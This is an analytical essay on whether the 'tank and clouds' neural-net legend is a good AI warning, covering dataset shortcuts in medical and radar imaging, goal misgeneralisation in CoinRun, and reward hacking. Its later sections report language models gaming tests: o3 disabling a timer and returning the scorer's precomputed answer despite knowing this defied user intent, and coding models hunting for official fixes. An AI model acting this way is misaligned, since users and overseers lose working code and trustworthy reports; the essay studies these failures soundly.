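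In 2024, Dartmouth Health researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024), and the networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025). Beans leave no known mark on a knee, so the networks presumably relied on other things that correlate with diet. The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment, among other factors. The scores are modest, but if the question had been medically plausible, they could have been mistaken for a real finding.

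### Military vehicles

The nearest real counterpart to the tank story is MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. US defence agencies released it in the late 1990s. The vehicles include two tanks, the T-62 and the T-72, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023). *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that the same vehicles stood in the same places in the training and test images, so a network can recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

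In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how well a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. Each image was 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels and trained a network on the narrow frame that remained. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The first four of Gwern's safeguards were in place, as Shaya used a pretrained convolutional network, standardised the contrast of each image and used augmentation.

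Shaya ran the same test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five different scenes.

| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle and nearby ground | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

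The high scores for background alone prove that the shortcut is available, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The last row is better evidence that it does. In new scenes, hiding most of the background raised accuracy by eight points, so the background had been misleading the network. Accuracy was still far below the 87.3% in familiar scenes. The shortcut may explain some of the remaining loss, because the squares Shaya left visible were 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle took up only about 45, so plenty of ground was still visible. The rest may be ordinary distribution shift.

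*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces part of the MSTAR cue to the ratio of the vehicle's echo strength to the ground's. Randomly varying this ratio made networks rely less on the ground, but large networks still used the ground's texture.

MSTAR differs from the tale in that its networks had to tell vehicles apart, not detect whether one was there, and researchers have been publishing warnings about the background since 2004. MSTAR is also a research benchmark, and the X-ray networks were research models. None of these cases is what Gwern asked for, a deployed system that dataset bias made useless. But they count against his view that the problem is uncommon, because the same fault appears with images of insects, fish, lungs and armoured vehicles, often in data that many teams have used for years.

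### Heat maps and larger models

Gwern expects heat maps to reveal that a network is biased before it goes into use, as they did for Dietterich. Shaya also cites a 2018 study in which heat maps showed that an MSTAR network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles, but researchers had by then known about the background problem for 14 years.

Zech and colleagues' heat maps were less decisive. They highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, which helped the network identify the hospital. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in a picture were each enough to identify the hospital, so the cue was nearly everywhere and no single bright spot could reveal it. The network could also tell two Mount Sinai departments apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images themselves. The departments used different makes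 of scanner, one of which stored its pictures with black and white reversed.

These cases don't show how often heat maps expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people look for a planted cue without knowing what it is. The experiment with a wolf-and-husky classifier deliberately trained to rely on snow comes close, but snow is an easy cue to recognise.

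A more direct check is to alter a picture and see whether the classifier's answer changes. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. Training on the edited X-rays largely corrected the shortcuts the researchers tested for, but it created a new one. Each edit added signs of only one disease, and the retrained network tended to miss a disease when another was present.

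Gwern also expects networks to rely on shortcuts less as they train on more data and more tasks. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored higher on both collections, 79.2% to 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% to 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. On whole images the two scored almost the same, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Shaya tried only one such model and one way of training it.

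*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that models trained on images paired with text also use the chest-drain shortcut. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined the internal features of large medical models. Using these features, a simple classifier could identify the scanner's maker (out of 15) with 85.7% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 46.6%. The features therefore still contain the information needed for a shortcut, although this doesn't prove that the models use it for diagnosis.

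Other results are more encouraging. *RoentMod* found that models trained on much larger groups of patients did better than its own models on X-rays from new sources. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), pretraining on images from two sources raised the AUC on a third by about 0.095.

The worked example suggests why the variety of the training data may matter more than its size. Adding a million photographs of tanks under the same sky would leave the weights at 3 to 1, while adding a modest number taken in mixed weather would change them. X-rays and radar images come from relatively few machines and places, so large models trained on ordinary photographs may well do better than these results suggest.

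## Whether the story is a good warning about AI

Gwern argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that misspecified goals are a greater danger than dataset bias, and this argument doesn't depend on whether the tank story is true. A system with a misspecified goal becomes good at a task its designers didn't intend, whereas dataset bias makes it do the intended task badly.

### Bad data and bad goals

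Once in use, a classifier that relies on the weather will misidentify tanks on sunny days. Each mistake gives its developers a new example of a tank in sunshine, and training on such examples weakens the shortcut. Gwern therefore calls dataset bias "a self-limiting problem", particularly for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by acting and receiving rewards.

A misspecified goal doesn't correct itself in this way, because the system is doing well by the only measure used in training. A better learning algorithm is also more likely to find any flaw in the reward. Gwern adds that this can happen suddenly, and that the flaw usually looks obvious only afterwards.

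Gwern also thinks badly chosen goals are far more common than serious dataset bias, because people think about where their data come from but not about the consequences of wrong answers. He gives no figures, and his claim that people think about where their data come from is doubtful. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for researchers, Lones (2021) warns that people sometimes use a dataset just because it is easy to get.

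Gwern's clearest example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, which were meant to encourage it to race. Instead it went round in circles hitting targets and never finished. More experience of the game would not have helped, because circling earned more reward than racing.

Another of his cases is less clear-cut. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal, using rewards from a second network that had learned to predict how people would judge the arm's performance. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived. Gwern counts this as a wrong reward, but the reward was wrong because of the data, since people judged the arm from a view that hid its distance from the goal. Pictures from a second angle would probably have shown the gap. Gwern hesitates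 over a similar case, in which an evolutionary program meant to design an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the laboratory's computers. He asks whether the laboratory was, in effect, a biased dataset.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using the resulting classifier to define what more intelligent machines value. Yudkowsky uses the tank story to attack this plan, objecting that labelled examples do not settle which concept a machine has learned.

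A small example shows why. A picture of four pixels, each black or white, can take 2^4 = 16 forms. A concept sorts these 16 pictures into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. If people label ten of the pictures, six remain, and 2^6 = 64 concepts agree with every label. Half of those concepts classify any given unlabelled picture as "yes" and half as "no", so the labels alone favour neither answer. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white picture 256 pixels square, which has 2^65,536 possible forms and therefore 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

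A learning program must therefore favour some concepts over others for reasons that are not in the data, a preference researchers call its inductive bias. In the tank story, "tank" and "cloudy" both fit all the labels, and the network's bias favours "cloudy". In Hibbard's plan, photographs of smiling people fit "happy human" but also fit "anything shaped like a smile", including microscopic smiley faces that a superintelligence could manufacture in huge numbers. Yudkowsky expects such a machine to seem safe while it is weak, because pleasing its programmers is then the only way it can produce smiles.

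None of this depends on the tank story being true. The counting is arithmetic, and Dietterich's insects and bubbles would illustrate it just as well. But the counting doesn't show how often machines learn the wrong concept. If every concept that fits the labels were equally likely to be learned, no classifier would beat chance on new pictures, and classifiers routinely do. We need experiments to find out which concepts real learning programs tend to learn, and therefore how bad the problem is.

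Yudkowsky's argument exposes a gap in Gwern's. When a classifier supplies the reward, a bias in its training data becomes a misspecified goal. One of Gwern's examples comes close to this. In the video game Road Runner, agents learn to die on purpose at a particular moment because repeating the first level earns more points than moving on. Researchers trained a second network to block fatal moves, which cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. It could not prevent them all, because an agent trying many moves could find ways to die that didn't resemble the blocker's training examples. In this situation, a better learner will be better at finding gaps in the training data.

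### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Gwern's division is hardest to apply to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

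The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. To find out what one agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to find the wall where the coin used to be.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, mostly by running into it on the way. A crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

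The cause is the same as in the tank story. Training on 100,000 levels did not help because the coin was at the end of every one, just as the clouds were in every photo of tanks. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. But the outcome looks like the danger Gwern attributes to bad goals, since the agent competently does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can be worse than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage.

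| Case | Labels or reward in training | Score on that measure when the system goes wrong | Would different data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank story | Correct | Falls to chance | Yes, photographs in mixed weather |
| CoinRun | Correct | Falls | Yes, coins in varied places |
| Boat race | Wrong | Stays high | No |
| Robot arm | Wrong where the camera misleads the judges | Stays high | Probably, views from other angles |

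The third column gives the best reason to keep Gwern's distinction. Anyone who keeps counting coins in CoinRun will see that something is wrong, but the score in the boat race looks good despite the failure.

### When errors correct themselves

Dataset bias limits itself only if someone notices the error, finds the right answer and retrains the system before the damage is permanent. In the tank story, the Pentagon's extra photographs reveal the error, but often nobody supplies such a test. For example, when a network that relies on chest drains misses a collapsed lung, the mistake becomes a training example only if a doctor finds the condition some other way.

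New data can even reinforce a bias. The book *New Dark Age* describes PredPol, a program that uses police records to forecast where crimes will happen and constantly updates itself with new records. Police forces send patrols to those places. Officers are likely to record more crime where they patrol, so the new records may seem to confirm a wrong forecast.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested agents that had the feedback they needed. One had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

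Another agent in the same paper never stopped learning, which is when Gwern expects errors to correct themselves. It was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cleared the whole area and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. But when the researchers changed the rules so that a cleared area never regrew, the agent still cut down all the trees, and further learning could not bring them back.

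### Reward hacking in language models

Gwern's worry about goals looks stronger now than when he wrote the essay. His examples of reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend, came mostly from games and simulated robots. Reward hacking has since become common in language models that write and run code.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports on OpenAI's o3, which METR had tested before its release. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks where it could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks it happened in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, o3 wrote code that disabled the timing, then found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated.

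The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, but o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention. On another task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even though METR told it that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. Yudkowsky's problem was how to convey the intended concept to a machine, whereas o3 could evidently identify what the user wanted but did not reliably do it.

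The best evidence for Gwern's claim that stronger training makes a bad goal worse is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). The paper sets up eight situations in which a model could score well by misbehaving, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. It compares four pairs of models, each pairing an earlier model with a version given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Part of the reason is that some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, which fits Gwern's argument well.

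But more capable models do not always cheat more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and cheated in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of cheating, at 13.9%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero was trained from, but warns against inferring any general effect of scale from such comparisons. A model's training seems to affect how often it cheats at least as much as its capability does.

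These studies show that misspecified goals are a frequent problem, but they can't confirm Gwern's ranking because none of them measured the harm from dataset bias in the same systems. METR also considered the cheating it saw relatively harmless because it was easy to detect. Developers who spot a cheat can repair the scoring program, so a visible reward hack can be as self-limiting as a visible dataset bias. METR fears that developers will instead penalise the model whenever they catch it cheating, which would teach it to cheat in ways they can't see.

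The two problems can also occur together. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models on hard problems and found that nearly all of them tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for instance by searching a project's history for the official fix. The researchers interpret this as a "learned shortcut" from training tasks in which the answer was available. The models kept looking for it even after the researchers had blocked access to it. A faulty training reward would explain how the behavior began, but continuing it after the answer became inaccessible is a failure to adapt to new conditions, as in CoinRun.

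### Teaching with a legend

Fraser (1998) is right that the tank story doesn't have to be true to explain a mechanism. A school problem about two trains teaches speed whether or not the trains exist. But Fraser also uses the story as evidence that people can hardly ever work out what a large trained network is doing, because for a long time nobody could explain the failure. That detail is evidence only if it is true, and in Minsky's version the explanation took a few hours.

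*New Dark Age* has the same problem. It tells the story at length, calls it "probably apocryphal", and concludes that AI will be "ultimately inscrutable" to people. But in the story, the investigators find out what the machine had learned.

Admitting doubt about the story at least answers Gwern's complaint that the legend lowers standards of evidence, provided people pass the admission on, which they don't always do. Armstrong and colleagues mention the tank classifier in the same sentence as a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They cite a news report for the car and Fraser's page for the tanks, but don't mention that the tank story may be untrue.

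Gwern's other objections also apply to true stories. A single true case can't show students how common dataset bias is either, although it does prove the failure can happen. Gwern worries about funny failures because a modern network may work flawlessly until someone feeds it an input designed to fool it, but the true story of a boat going round in circles is just as funny. Some of his replacement stories are also poorly sourced. He quotes three anecdotes about robots and simulated agents from the researcher Alex Irpan, who admits they are all second-hand.

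True stories also change as people retell them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) tested whether explanations of a classifier's answers help people spot a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow or background. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

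A year later, as Gwern points out, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as the story of a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Unlike with the tank story, anyone can check the original paper and correct the mistake.

The same paper describes a real accident that would be a better example for teachers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier on a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a separate set of texts about religion. They then removed many of the words that predicted the answer only in the newsgroup collection. The new version scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the separate texts. Anyone relying on the usual test, the held-out posts, would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers add that many others had unknowingly published classifiers with the same fault.
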